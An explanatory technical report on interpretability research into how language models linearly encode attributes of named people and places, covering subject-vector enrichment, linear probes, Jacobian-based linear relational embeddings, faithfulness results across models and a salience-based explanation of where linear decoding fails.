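# Linear encodings of the attributes of named people and places in language models

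## How a language model holds a name, and how an attribute is read from it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes the probability of every possible next word or piece of a word. Doing this well requires factual information. For example, after "Miles Davis plays the", a good model gives "trumpet" a high probability. That fact isn't in the text, so it must come from the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. As the model processes the text, the fact must also appear somewhere in the vectors (long lists of numbers) that it computes for each word.

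Researchers have found that simple arithmetic can often recover facts about a named person or place from the vector that a language model computes for the name. They multiply each number in the vector by a fixed weight and add up the results. With suitable weights, the sum can indicate whether a person was a musician, what year she died, or how far north a city lies. The named person, place or organisation is usually called an entity, and a fact about it is called an attribute. A formula that only multiplies by constants and adds is linear. This report examines how much such formulas recover about an entity and what their success means.

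### From text to hidden states

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Miles Davis plays the" becomes four tokens, *Miles*, *Davis*, *plays* and *the*. The model splits rarer names into more tokens, so the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea becomes *Piet*, *ro*, *Men* and *nea*. Each token gets a starting vector from a lookup table, and this vector passes through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters used in much of this research, has 28 layers. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state.

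Each layer of a transformer, the standard design for language models, changes the hidden state by adding to it:

new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Attention is the only part that moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes weights over that token and the ones before it, since these models run from left to right, and adds in a weighted mix of information from their hidden states. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that works on each token's vector separately. Many researchers think of it as a lookup store, in which a certain pattern in the input triggers a certain addition to the output.

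After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token, *the*, by a matrix called the decoder head. This yields one score for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 in GPT-J, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. Whatever the model holds about Miles Davis enters at the first two tokens, so attention has to carry it to the fourth to affect the prediction.

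### The last token of the name

Most studies look for the attributes of Miles Davis at the token *Davis* rather than at *Miles*. At *Miles* the sentence could still be about anyone with that first name, whereas at *Davis* attention can draw on both tokens. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give this reason in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, noting that only the last position in a name can attend to all the others. The literature writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Miles Davis, plays the instrument, trumpet), where the relation links the entity to the attribute's value. Because the name is the subject of the triple, the hidden state at its last token is called the subject vector.

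Because the model processes text from left to right, it computes the vector at *Davis* before it processes *plays the*. The vector would be the same if the sentence continued with *was born in*. For attributes to be available there, the model therefore has to add many of them at once, before the text indicates which one is needed. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) describe how, about halfway through the layers, the vector for Miles Davis contains the fact that he plays the trumpet along with others, such as his birth in Alton, Illinois. Adding attributes to the subject's vector in this way is called enrichment.

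The evidence for enrichment comes from two older papers that nearly all later work builds on. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, three times on each of 1,000 factual statements. The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the starting vectors of the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the normal run. Restoring the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. Most of that recovery seemed to come from the MLPs, since restoring an MLP output at this position recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for an attention output.

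Geva and colleagues then asked what the subject vector contains. They applied the decoder head to it early, as if it were a final hidden state, and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man" these include *Marvel*, *Ultron* and *Stark*. They scored the vector by the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The share rises through the layers to nearly 50% at the last token of the name, well above the other positions they tested. When they set the outputs of ten consecutive early MLPs to zero at that position, the share fell by about 88%. Doing the same to attention lowered the share by less than 30%.

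This score measures whether the top tokens are related to the subject, which is weaker than measuring whether they state facts about it. The top tokens for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, include *Indonesia* and *Jakarta* but also *Thailand* and *Bangkok*. The experiment also zeroes the MLP output in ten layers, and Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Intrusion Pathway* that deleting an MLP's whole output removes more than the associations in it. I trust the exact 88% less than the finding that early MLPs matter for enrichment.

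Geva and colleagues describe factual recall in three steps, of which enrichment is the first. In the second, information about the relation ("plays the") reaches the final token. In the third, attention at the final token extracts the requested attribute from the subject vector. In the middle and upper layers, blocking attention from the final token to the name reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Applying the decoder head directly to the subject vector ranks the right answer, on average, about 1,000th among all tokens. The vector holds many other attributes too, and extracting the requested one takes some operation specific to the relation.

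Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) still describe recall in these steps in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*. Kukreja and colleagues measured enrichment again in five open models, among them Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They found that MLP outputs at a name favour that subject's attributes over another subject's, and that an irrelevant sentence in front of the question barely changes this signal. However, the roles of MLPs and attention may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the importance of early MLPs in GPT-style models but finds that Qwen-based models rely more on attention. Both results can be right, since MLPs can enrich a name even if attention contributes more to recall.

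Reading only the last token of a name also has limits. A model first has to assemble fragments into words. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, found that this takes one to five layers in models with rotary position encoding, a common way of marking word order, and five to ten in models with an older scheme. Even then, the last token does not always hold the full name. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, trained a prompt vector that makes a model write out a full name from the hidden state of its last token alone. The best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so the models clearly treat names as units. With the surrounding text available, the score for names rose to 93%. A model that can look back at earlier tokens does not have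 to store much of the spelling in the last one. The test does not show whether attributes are also stored outside the last token.

### A linear formula in three dimensions

Real subject vectors have thousands of numbers, but suppose a model gave each name only three, *x*, *y* and *z*, and a researcher wanted to read from them whether the person was born in France. She collects a few names for which she knows the answer and looks for weights and a constant that give a positive result for people born in France and a negative one for everybody else. With the invented vectors below, 2*x* − *y* + *z* − 1 gives the correct sign for the first four names.

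| Name | Vector | 2*x* − *y* + *z* − 1 | Born in France |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Édith Piaf | (2, 1, 1) | 3 | yes |
| Louis Pasteur | (1, 0, 2) | 3 | yes |
| Miles Davis | (0, 2, 1) | −2 | no |
| Marie Curie | (1, 2, 0) | −1 | no |
| Claude Debussy (not used for fitting) | (2, 0, 1) | 4 | yes |
| Frédéric Chopin (not used for fitting) | (2, 2, 1) | 2 | no |

A formula like this is a linear probe, a linear predictor that researchers train to read a labelled property from hidden states. The information about France lies in the direction (2, −1, 1), not in any one of the three numbers, and the probe measures how far each vector extends along that direction.

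The first four rows prove nothing. Four points that do not lie in one plane can always be separated by some linear formula, whatever the labels, even if the researcher assigned them by tossing a coin. Real probes face the same danger on a larger scale. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, fitted probes with 4,096 to 8,192 weights for each quantity they wanted to read. The remedy is to test on names that played no part in the fitting, and to penalise large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark use ridge regression, which picks the weights W that minimise

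‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where each row of A is the hidden state of one name, Y holds the true values, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the invented example, the formula is right about Debussy but wrong about Chopin, who was born in Poland and spent much of his life in Paris. The formula may be detecting a connection with France rather than birth there. Its correct result for Curie, one of the first four names, counts against this because she also worked in Paris, but one such case is weak evidence. Real probes raise the same doubt, which only well-chosen test cases can resolve.

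To read the country of birth and not just a yes or no, the researcher can fit one formula for France, one for Poland, one for the United States and so on, and stack them. The weights form a matrix W and the constants form a vector b, so the whole computation on a subject vector s is Ws + b. This is an affine map. Strictly speaking, a linear map has no constant, but the literature uses "linear" for both. Hernandez and colleagues use affine maps with a different output. Each relation has its own map, which takes the subject vector to an approximation of the model's own last-layer hidden state, and the decoder head then produces the object from that approximation.

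For numbers such as a year of death, the usual measure of success is R², the share of a quantity's variance that the predictor explains on unseen items:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors of the predictor) / (sum of squared errors of always guessing the mean)

Suppose three people died in 1900, 1950 and 2000. Guessing the mean, 1950, for each gives squared errors of 2,500, 0 and 2,500, which total 5,000. A probe that predicts 1910, 1950 and 1980 has squared errors of 100, 0 and 400, so its R² is 1 − 500/5,000 = 0.9. A perfect probe scores 1, and one no better than guessing the mean scores 0. A probe that does worse than the mean has a negative score. For example, one that reversed the order and predicted 2000, 1950 and 1900 would score −3.

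### Where the idea came from

The idea that a network might arrange people in a vector space by their attributes long predates language models of this kind. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small network on two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people and 12 relations such as father and aunt. He trained it on 100 of the 104 facts that, by his count, the trees contain. Each person was a single active input unit, so the input made no two people more alike than any others. The network had to represent each person with only six numbers. After training, one of these mainly distinguished English from Italian, another gave the generation, and another the branch of the family. The network got all four held-out facts right in one run and three in the other.

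None of the six numbers encoded a person's sex. According to Hinton, this is because the relation already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so knowing the sex of the person asked about would not help the network predict it. In this small case, then, the attributes the vectors encoded depended on what the training task required.

Paccanaro and Hinton (2000), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, made the linear part explicit by representing each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. They trained both so that multiplying the subject's vector by the relation's matrix gives a result near the object's vector. Their simplest example places the digits 0 to 9 around a circle, 36 degrees apart, so that "+3" is a rotation by 108 degrees. The digit 4, at 144 degrees, moves to 252 degrees, where 7 is. After training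 on 70 of the 90 possible such facts, the method completed all 90. On Hinton's family trees, with vectors of only three numbers, it correctly completed 12 facts held back from training.

Their method trains the vectors so that linear maps will work. A language model instead learns to predict text, and researchers look for linear maps afterwards. Finding one in a language model is therefore more surprising and harder to interpret.

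Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, took that later step with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector computed from the words that occur near it. Their vectors for 260 countries and 1,645 cities each had 1,000 numbers and were made from a news corpus of 100 billion tokens. For each attribute in the knowledge base Freebase, they fitted a logistic regression, a linear formula followed by a squashing function, and tested it on places left out of the fitting. Errors were around 30% lower than those from always guessing the most common value or the mean. Among the numerical attributes of countries, latitude and longitude were predicted best. A country's predicted rank was typically off by 7% of the length of the ranked list, compared with 30% for the baseline.

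The numeric ISO codes of countries, which follow a roughly alphabetical order, did worse than the baseline, as expected, since they have little to do with how people write about a country. International calling codes look just as arbitrary but did very well. They follow geography, with codes beginning with 2 mostly in Africa and those beginning with 3 in southern and eastern Europe. A formula that seems to read a country's calling code may therefore actually be reading its region.

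### What can be read, and what the model relies on

These static vectors are built only from word co-occurrence, yet they already encode a good deal of geography. Reading latitude from a language model's hidden state is therefore not, by itself, evidence of anything more elaborate. The first things to establish about any linear formula are which attributes it recovers, how precisely, and whether it recovers the attribute itself or only something correlated with it.

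The second question is what information the model uses to answer. Gurnee and Tegmark state that good predictions from a probe do not imply that the model uses the information. The probe's weights are not part of the model, which may produce the answer "trumpet" from another part of the same vector. The attention-blocking experiment of Geva and colleagues shows that the answer depends on information from the name, but not that it depends on the direction a probe has found. An attribute is decodable if a researcher can read it from a hidden state, and used if the model's output depends on that encoding. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the hidden state while the model runs and records whether the answer changes.

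## Fitting a linear map from a name to an attribute

The formula for birth in France came from labelled examples. Hernandez and colleagues (ICLR, a machine-learning conference, 2024) obtained linear formulas without training anything, by differentiating the model. They wanted to know whether one matrix and one constant vector could replace all the layers GPT-J uses to get from its vector for "Miles Davis" to the word "trumpet".

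### Straightening the model's own function

Take the text "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the subject vector at *Davis* after some early or middle layer, and let o be the last-layer hidden state at *the*. If a researcher holds the rest of the text fixed and changes only s, then o changes too, so o is a function of s:

o = F(s)

F is the part of GPT-J that runs after the chosen layer, with one vector as its input. A text about another attribute, such as "Miles Davis was born in", gives a different F. None of these functions is linear, because attention, the MLPs and the normalisation steps are all nonlinear.

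Close up, however, any smooth function is nearly straight. Near a particular subject vector s₀,

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

This is a first-order Taylor expansion. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F at s₀. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the *i*-th number of the output changes with the *j*-th number of the input. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096 numbers, so J contains nearly 17 million derivatives. Collecting the terms that do not depend on s gives

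F(s) ≈ Js + (F(s₀) − Js₀)

which is an affine map.

The expansion is only reliable near s₀. A map computed at Miles Davis need not work for the tuba player Carol Jantsch, whose vector may be far away. The hypothesis of Hernandez and colleagues is that for some relations it does work, because F is close to linear over all the subjects to which the relation applies. To make the map depend less on any one name, they compute the Jacobian and the constant for eight examples and average them:

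W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

For each of the eight facts, the prompt starts with the other seven written out in full, which makes GPT-J more likely to continue with an instrument than with another plausible word. More examples would probably add little, since the results for most relations level off after about five.

The averaging assumes that, over many subjects, any deviation of F from a linear function averages to zero, and so does the slope of that deviation. Measurements by the same researchers show that the slope does not.

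### Why the slope needs scaling

The averaged matrix W predicts changes that are too small. This can happen even with a function of a single number, such as F(s) = tanh(2s), which is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Suppose the only two examples are s = −1 and s = 1.

At these two points F is about −0.96 and 0.96, so the true change between them is about 1.93. The slope at each point is only 0.14. Averaging the slopes gives W = 0.14, and averaging the two constants, −0.82 and 0.82, gives b = 0. The map therefore predicts a change of 0.14 × 2, or about 0.28. This is too small because both slopes were measured on flat parts of the curve, and the curve is much steeper between them.

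Multiplying W by 6.8 corrects the prediction at both points. The scaled line has the right sign everywhere, but its values are still wrong elsewhere. At s = 0.5, for example, it gives 0.48, while the true value is 0.76.

Something similar happens in GPT-J. Hernandez and colleagues moved in a straight line from one subject vector to another, added up the true slope along the way, and compared the total with the change that W predicts. The true change was about 2.5 times as large for the sport an athlete plays and 4.2 times as large for a country's capital. They attribute the shortfall to layer normalisation, a step that rescales vectors to a standard size inside the network, so that a change in the length of the input does not carry through to the output. Their remedy is a single number β, greater than 1, that makes the map steeper:

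LRE(s) = βWs + b

This is the relation's linear relational embedding (LRE). According to *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025), it differs from Hinton's original, purely linear scheme in having the constant b and the factor β.

The size of the change can affect which token scores highest because b is the same for every subject. Suppose that b alone gives *piano* a score of 3 and *trumpet* a score of 2, and that the vector for Miles Davis adds 0.6 to *trumpet*. Without scaling, *piano* scores higher, by 3 to 2.6. With β = 2.25, the addition grows to 1.35 and *trumpet* scores higher, with 3.35. Rohweder and colleagues explain β in the same way, saying that without scaling, the part that all subjects share dominates and the map returns much the same object for everybody.

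The results for GPT-J fit this account. At β = 0 the map ignores the name but still agrees with the model in 17% of cases, averaged over all relations. Agreement rises to 43% at β = 1 and 59% at β = 2.25, then falls to 52% at β = 5. Hernandez and colleagues use a single β for each model. They chose 2.25 for GPT-J because it gave the closest match between agreement and success in a separate editing test, which uses the inverted map to change the model's answer. The curve is fairly flat around 2.25, so the exact choice has little effect on the average.

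Rohweder and colleagues instead define the constant as the mean of F(sᵢ) − βJᵢsᵢ. A larger β therefore makes their map steeper around the example subjects, whereas in the original formula it also shifts all outputs by the same vector. The two versions are the same at β = 1 but can rank tokens differently at other values, so a β from one paper does not carry over to the other.

### The test on 47 relations

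An LRE is useful only if it works for names that played no part in its construction. The measure is faithfulness, the share of such subjects for which the LRE and the full model give the same top token:

highest-scoring token of D(LRE(s)) = highest-scoring token of D(F(s))

where D is the decoder head. The comparison is with the model's own answer and not with the truth. In practice the two coincide here, because Hernandez and colleagues kept only facts that the model gets right.

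The researchers assembled 47 relations with just over 11,000 facts. Of the relations, 26 are factual, such as a person's occupation or a company's headquarters. The others cover common sense (the colour of a fruit), language (the past tense of a verb) and bias (the gender that an occupation suggests). GPT-J got about half of the facts right. It named roughly 180 of nearly 1,000 mothers but almost every capital. For each relation, the researchers ran 24 trials, each with a different random set of eight examples, and averaged the results. They also ran a separate search for each relation to find the layer at which to read s.

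About 48% of the relations (22 of 46) exceeded 60% faithfulness. This figure, the one most often associated with the method, is less informative about people and places than it seems. Only seven of the 26 factual relations passed 60%, compared with 15 of the other 20. Among those 15, comparatives and past tenses scored 0.98 and 0.95. The factual relations that passed are a country's capital, largest city and language, and a person's sport, native language, university and band (for lead singers).

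The wording of the prompt has little effect on faithfulness. Hernandez and colleagues tried several phrasings for a few relations, including "The capital of X is" and "What is the capital of X? It is the city of". Faithfulness stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 for capitals, between 0.78 and 0.81 for sports, and between 0.41 and 0.46 for occupations. These differences are smaller than the variation between sets of examples, which had a standard deviation of about 0.06 to 0.14.

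The data contain only 24 countries with capitals, so setting aside eight examples leaves 16 for testing in any one trial. There are hundreds of athletes but only five sports, which makes a lucky match more likely. Occupations come from a list of 31, so a score of 0.41 is far above chance, although the LRE's prediction still differs from the model's in most cases.

Faithfulness also depends only on the first token of the object. *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "Bill Gates" and "Bill of Rights", which this measure cannot tell apart because both start with *Bill*. The problem is small for most relations but serious for universities, because the 69 universities in the data have only 37 different first tokens, with many called "University of" something. The score of 0.64 for that relation is therefore probably too high.

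Rohweder and colleagues found an extreme case with a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Its tokenizer splits a year such as 1743 into a bare space, *174* and *3*. For the years in which US presidents were born or elected, the LRE scored a perfect 1.000 because its output and the model's both began with a space. When they moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

### What simpler maps miss

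A high score could have a less interesting cause than a linear map from name to attribute. Hernandez and colleagues compared the LRE with four simpler procedures on the same data, and the LRE scored higher than all four in every category of relation.

The simplest approach is to apply the decoder head directly to the subject vector s. This works poorly, as it did for Geva and colleagues. If it worked, s would already contain the answer in the form of a next-word prediction, and no map would be needed.

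Another option is to add a constant vector to s, the average difference between o and s over the examples. Arithmetic on static word embeddings uses the same idea, with the step from France to Paris roughly the same as the step from Italy to Rome. Adding a constant vector scores low, so a relation is not merely a fixed shift, and the matrix W has to select and rearrange parts of the subject vector.

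The researchers also built LREs from the input embedding, the starting vector of the name's last token. These do much worse than LREs built from later layers, so clues in a name's spelling, such as a typically French surname that suggests a native language, can't alone explain how well the later-layer LREs work. The early layers add information that the LRE needs, as expected if enrichment takes place there.

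The last comparison, an ordinary linear regression from s to o fitted to the same eight examples, also performs worse than the LRE. For each output number, the regression has 4,096 weights to fit and only eight observations. A Jacobian contains far more information, because it describes how the output responds to a small change in any direction around an example. The comparison therefore shows that the Jacobian makes better use of a few examples, but doesn't show that regression is unsuitable.

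With more data, regression does find such maps. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used ridge regression to fit affine maps to three quarters of the available facts in each of 28 relations from the same dataset. They tested four models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. On the remaining facts, mean faithfulness was between 0.53 and 0.56, whereas always giving the relation's most common first token scored about 0.20. Their setup differs in several ways (for example, they average the hidden states over all tokens of a name), so the two methods can't be ranked from these figures. But two quite different methods had similar success, so the linearity is unlikely to be a quirk of taking derivatives.

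The seven solved examples come before the name, so the model has already processed text about instruments when it reaches "Miles Davis". The subject vector might hold the instrument only for that reason. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues applied the fitted LREs to vectors from prompts containing only the name. The results were similar, so the model adds these attributes even when nothing else in the prompt relates to them.

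### The rise and fall across layers

Faithfulness depends on the layer at which the researcher reads s. In GPT-J, an LRE for an athlete's sport works well between layers 7 and 17 and then fails abruptly. Many other relations follow a similar pattern, but the changes come at different layers. The best settings in the editing test used layer 3 for capitals, layer 6 for sports and layer 8 for occupations, all in the first third of the network.

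Enrichment explains the rise, and Hernandez and colleagues propose that what they call a mode switch explains the fall. A hidden state must both represent the current word and help predict the next one. In "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the word after *Messi* is *plays*, and information about his sport does not help predict it. They suggest that the model's later layers erase the facts about Messi to make room for the prediction.

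To test the idea, they reduced the prompt to a list without connecting words, with "LeBron James basketball", "Roger Federer tennis" and "Lionel Messi" on separate lines, so that the next word was the sport. With this prompt, faithfulness kept improving into the late layers, as expected if there is a mode switch.

However, the result has another possible explanation. In the bare list, the model predicts the sport at the last token of the name, so s and o belong to the same token. After the final layer they are the same vector, and a linear map between them cannot fail. In the full sentence, attention has to carry the sport from *Messi* to the end of the text, which Geva and colleagues found happens in the middle and upper layers. After that, changing the vector at *Messi* no longer affects the output, so the Jacobian shrinks towards zero and the LRE fails even if the vector still contains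 the sport.

Two observations favour this second reading, that the fall in faithfulness may mark the point where the model has finished extracting information from the name, not a point where it deletes that information. Hernandez and colleagues report that replacing the whole subject vector with that of another subject also loses its effect in deep layers. They suggest that later tokens have by then picked up information about the original subject from earlier layers. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes trained at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B stayed accurate up to the last layers, without any abrupt failure. This second piece of evidence is indirect, because the probes read properties of whole sentences and not attributes of names.

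### How this differs from a trained probe

A linear probe and an LRE are both affine maps applied to a hidden state, but a probe's weights are fitted to labels, while an LRE's are computed from the model's own derivatives. Hernandez and colleagues warn that a probe with enough data can learn to solve the task on its own, making the model look more knowledgeable than it is. The examples used to build an LRE only supply prompts at which to compute the derivatives. Researchers still choose β and the layer by looking at results, but tuning two or three settings leaves much less room for learning a task than fitting thousands of weights does.

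A probe for instruments also has fewer possible outputs than an LRE. It can only return an instrument its designer listed, whereas the LRE has to pick out *trumpet* from all the tokens in the vocabulary. Hernandez and colleagues use this property of LREs in the attribute lens, a visualisation tool that shows the decoded attribute at every layer and token.

Finally, unlike a probe, an LRE can only detect information that affects the model's output. This ties the LRE more closely to the model's behaviour, but an LRE can therefore fail where a probe succeeds.

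Valer and colleagues found several such failures. They compared LREs with trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using four properties of sentences: language, tense, truth, and whether the sentence states a fact or an opinion. They trained each probe to reproduce the model's own answer probabilities from the hidden state of the sentence alone. In the middle layer of Llama, the probes matched the model's answers with F1 scores (an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1) of 0.98 for language, 0.95 for tense, 0.94 for truth and 0.88 for fact or opinion. Probes trained on shuffled hidden states did far worse. The LREs came close to the probes only for truth, where they were slightly worse in Llama and slightly better in Gemma.

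The comparison is somewhat unfair to the LREs. They needed a different prompt, under which the models sometimes favoured one answer regardless of the sentence. The search for β also stopped at 5, which was the best value for three of the four properties in Llama, so a larger value might have done better. The results depend heavily on β, which has no obvious right value, and this is a weakness of the method itself. High faithfulness on unseen names is therefore good evidence that an attribute has a linear encoding, but low faithfulness is only fairly weak evidence that it doesn't. The method is also slow, as one LRE took about 30 minutes for a single layer, whereas training and testing probes on all layers took about 40 minutes.

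### Newer models

Hernandez and colleagues worked mainly with GPT-J (2021) and repeated their tests on GPT-2 XL (2019) and LLaMA-13B (early 2023), all of which are now old models. Relations that an LRE approximates well in one model tend to be approximated well in the others. Across relations, faithfulness in GPT-J has a rank correlation of 0.85 with faithfulness in GPT-2 XL and 0.71 with faithfulness in LLaMA-13B.

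In October 2026 Rohweder and colleagues repeated the measurement on OLMo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, for the 28 relations in the dataset whose subjects are named entities. Faithfulness varied as widely as before, with 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father. The table compares some of their results with those for GPT-J.

| Attribute | Different answers in the data | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
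| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capital of a country | 24 | 0.88 | 0.875 |
| Sport of an athlete | 5 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Native language | 30 | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Instrument | 6 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Occupation | 31 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Country of a landmark | 91 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.075 |

Most attributes score much higher in OLMo, but newer models are not necessarily more linear. Rohweder and colleagues tried 36 combinations of layer and β for each relation and kept the one that scored best on the same subjects they used to report results. They describe this as the original procedure, although Hernandez and colleagues used one β for the whole model. Picking the best of 36 scores inflates the result, especially with few test subjects. Capitals had fewer than ten. Of the 24 countries, eight served as examples in the prompt and eight as reference points for the Jacobian, so the 87.5%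 appears to mean seven countries out of eight.

The LRE did less well in another experiment in the same paper, which tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, such as Australia and Kazakhstan. OLMo names both cities correctly for all 22. With the layer and β fixed in advance, the LRE found the capital for only 12 of them. It succeeded for seven of the nine countries already in the dataset, but only five of the 13 that the researchers had added, which appear less often in text.

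## Attributes that a linear map does not capture

GPT-J correctly names the chief executives of 69 companies, but the linear maps that Hernandez and colleagues tried rarely reproduce those answers. Faithfulness for this relation is at most 6%, whichever layer and examples they used. It is also low for a person's father (7%) and mother (14%). These failures are not due to gaps in the model's knowledge, since the test includes only facts that it gets right. For some other relations, such as the city of a company's headquarters (21%) and the maker of a product (31%), the maps do better but still fail most of the time.

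Rohweder and colleagues found the same result in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. Even with the most favourable settings for each relation, faithfulness was 5% for chief executives and 7% for each parent. Faithfulness rose to 54% for headquarters and 68% for product makers.

### The number of possible answers

Hernandez and colleagues noticed that a linear map does worst on relations whose answers are names of people or companies. They suggest that there may be too many such names for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, and that it may use a more complicated encoding instead, perhaps spread over several layers. The data contain 968 different fathers and 287 chief executives, but only 24 capitals and five sports.

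A lack of room in the vector is unlikely to be the problem. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, use the fact that N answers can each have their own code of 6 × log₂N numbers, all +1 or −1, with any two codes far enough apart to distinguish. For 968 fathers, each code needs about 60 numbers, so ten attributes of this size stored side by side need about 600. GPT-J's vectors have 4,096. A linear map can then read one attribute by copying its block of numbers. This theoretical construction for a one-layer network shows that a linear encoding can handle a very large set of answers, but not that training produces such codes in GPT-J.

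The number of answers is also a poor guide to which relations fail. The data used for GPT-J contain 30 native languages and 30 product makers, yet faithfulness is 65% for the languages and 31% for the makers. Every country has a different capital, so the capitals in the test never appear among the eight examples, but the map still produces 88% of them. For OLMo-3-7B, Rohweder and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.36 across 28 relations between faithfulness and the average number of subjects that share an answer. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. With so few relations, 0.36 could be chance (p = 0.064).

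### What an entity is known for

Rohweder and colleagues look for the cause in the subject vectors instead of the relations. They propose that an LRE works when the answer is salient, meaning prominent in the subject vector before the text requires it. For example, a text about Kenya will probably mention Nairobi whatever aspect of the country it covers, but a text about a footballer seldom mentions his mother unless she is the topic.

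To measure salience, they adapted the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced to find the words that a hidden state inclines a model to produce. For each layer, the Jacobian lens is a single matrix, averaged over 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions in them:

J = mean of ∂(last-layer state at token t′) / ∂(hidden state at token t), with t′ at or after t

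Multiplying a hidden state by J and applying the decoder head gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest scores go to tokens that the hidden state tends to make more likely, immediately or later in the text. Averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one prompt.

An LRE also averages Jacobians, but only over prompts about one relation, and only for the position just before the answer. The entity lens of Rohweder and colleagues lies between the two. They take several reference entities of one type, such as countries, and put each into the neutral prompt "X is known for". For each reference they compute the Jacobian Jᵢ, which describes how the last-layer state at the end of the prompt changes with the subject vector sᵢ in layer 17. Another country e, with subject vector sₑ, then gets one of two readings:

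noncontrastive lens: mean of Jᵢsₑ

contrastive lens: mean of Jᵢ(sₑ − sᵢ)

Neither version includes the constant that an LRE adds, so neither needs the factor β, which would multiply every score by the same number and leave their order unchanged.

The contrastive lens subtracts whatever e has in common with the references. If e is Russia and the references include Spain and Italy, this is meant to remove "Europe" and bring out words like "vodka" and "Kremlin". The subtraction can also remove the answer. For 61 French speakers, the token *French* had a median rank of 47 when none of the eight references was a French speaker, but 665 when all eight were. With the noncontrastive lens, the median rank stayed between 55 and 82.

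To score a relation, the researchers first record the model's own answer for each subject, using an ordinary prompt about that relation. Then they look up the rank of this answer in the output of the lens. The relation's score is

A = −(median of log₁₀ rank)

so a typical rank of 10 gives −1 and a typical rank of 1,000 gives −3. The lens itself is the same for every relation with the same type of subject. Nevertheless, across the 28 relations, the score from the contrastive lens has a rank correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness.

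The table shows some of the data for OLMo-3-7B. The third column shows how often a distinctive word of the right answer appeared in a separate check, in which the model continued two neutral openings about each subject ("X is best known for" and "Here are some facts about X. First,") for 90 tokens each.

| Attribute | Subjects per answer | Answer appears in free text | Typical rank in the lens | Faithfulness |
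| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country of a city | 1.3 | 96% | 3 | 0.89 |
| Capital of a country | 1.0 | 29% | 7 | 0.88 |
| Sport of an athlete | 63.6 | 69% | 17 | 0.95 |
| Continent of a landmark | 189.4 | not measured | 270 | 0.92 |
| Occupation | 26.5 | 25% | 550 | 0.71 |
| Father | 1.0 | 11% | 5,100 | 0.07 |
| Mother | 1.0 | 10% | 15,000 | 0.07 |
| Headquarters of a company | 4.1 | 23% | 17,000 | 0.54 |
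| University | 1.3 | 32% | 24,000 | 0.59 |
| Chief executive | 1.0 | not measured | 32,000 | 0.05 |

The lens and the LRE both average Jacobians from the same model, and both use only the first token of the answer. If Jacobians describe the model badly for some kinds of names, both measures will be low, and their correlation will be weak evidence about salience. The free texts provide a check that involves no derivatives. Across the 14 relations for which Rohweder and colleagues generated them, the share of texts that mention the answer has a rank correlation of 0.57 with how often the lens puts the answer in its top five. In their published figures, the same share has a rank correlation of about 0.70 with faithfulness. This second comparison leaves out the lens, so the link between salience and linear decoding does not depend on it.

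The lens's correlation with faithfulness is positive in all seven models, but its strength is less certain, and I would rely only on the sign. The correlation ranges from 0.42 to 0.77 across the models and both versions of the lens. Applying the decoder head directly to the subject vector is much simpler and predicts faithfulness better than either version in GPT-J (0.47) and Qwen3-8B (0.79), but it does badly in OLMo-3-7B (0.21). The lens's correlation also depends on the wording of the neutral prompt. In Qwen3-8B, adding a line break before the name raised the contrastive lens's correlation from 0.34 to 0.66. Rohweder and colleagues had a technical reason for the line break, since subject vectors at the very start of a text were unusually large, but they looked for a remedy only after seeing the low correlation.

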